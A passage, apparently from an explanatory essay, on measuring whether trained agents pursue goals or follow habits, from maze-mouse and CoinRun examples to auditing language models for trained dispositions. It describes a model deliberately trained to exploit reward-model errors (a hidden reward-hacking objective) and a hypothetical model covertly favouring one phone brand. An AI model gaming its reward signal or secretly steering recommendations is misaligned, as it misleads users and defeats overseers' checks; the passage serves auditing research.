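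| Retrain with the cheese at the top left and compare policies in the middle of the room | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Add a pocket with walls to the right and above | Gets stuck | Goes around |

The scores are equal because the least committed policy for this goal takes each of the 70 shortest routes from the bottom left to the top right equally often, so a mouse's score doesn't depend on which of them it takes. A route has eight steps with four possible moves each, so a random guess leaves 16 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the goal reduces this to log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits, and the difference is the score of 9.9 bits.

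Retraining gives the most misleading result. Retrained with the cheese at the top left, the first mouse would presumably learn to go left if it could and otherwise up. Its step in the middle of the room would then reveal which reward it was trained on, giving 1 bit. A mouse that seeks the corner goes up half of the time under either reward, so its step reveals only 0.5 bits. The mouse with no goal inside it therefore has the higher value. The training process was directed at the cheese, but it produced a habit, much like the thermostat.

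Inspecting the policies could distinguish the two mice if the policies were easy to read. The first mouse's policy, written as a decision tree, would have one test and two possible moves. In a neural network, copying activations between rooms might reveal a channel that registers whether the square to the right is open. But failing to find a channel for the corner would be weak evidence that none exists, since the researcher might have looked in the wrong place.

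The pocket is the simplest test because it blocks the rule but leaves a path to the corner open. The first mouse pushes against the wall indefinitely, which Langosco and colleagues would call a capability failure. If the auditor leaves the room empty and moves the cheese, the same mouse walks efficiently to the corner and misses the cheese, which looks like goal misgeneralization. The failure the auditor reports therefore depends on the test environment.

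The permeable wall in CoinRun left a similar question open, because the agent would walk through it whether it had a goal of moving right or a habit of pressing the button for right. The maze agent has to take detours, so it can't be following a rule as simple as the mouse's, but a longer list of rules could handle those detours and fail only at obstacles that weren't in training. An auditor can test which obstacles the agent copes with, and this matters more for predicting its behavior than whether "goal" is the right word.

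### Prompted goals and trained dispositions in language models

Language models often have both kinds of objective at once. A prompt can state a goal, which an auditor can replace without changing the rest of the text. Training can also instill a disposition, such as a tendency to favor one brand, that is not mentioned in the prompt and remains when the prompt is deleted or replaced.

A goal-information profile covers only the prompted goal, but the default policy can hint at the model's disposition. Suppose a model recommends one of two phones. Phone X has the better battery and phone Y the lower price, and the prompt asks for each quality equally often. An obedient model recommends X half of the time overall, and its goal information is 1 bit. If the audited model recommends X every time the prompt asks for battery life and 30% of the time when it asks for a low price, its default is 65%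 and its goal information is 0.49 bits. The low goal information shows that the model neglects the stated goal, and the default shows that it leans toward X. This works only because the auditor chose a comparison in which the right default was known and the brand mattered. The same model might have a perfect profile on prompts about recipes.

If the developers have kept the model from before a training stage, an auditor can treat that stage as the variable. Suppose the earlier model recommends X in 50% of cases on a neutral prompt and the later one in 90%. With the two models equally weighted, the recommendation carries 0.15 bits of information about which model produced it. Measuring such differences over many prompts would show where training changed the model's behavior. It would also pick up harmless changes of style, and it would not explain why the model favors X.

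In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a disposition into a language model to test whether auditors could find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about errors in reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. One such error was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others described only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of separate habits.

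Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done. Three found the hidden objective, using searches of the training data, behavioral tests and analysis of the network's activations. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. The training data also contained documents that described the errors in plain words, which would make this objective easier to find than one that arose by accident.
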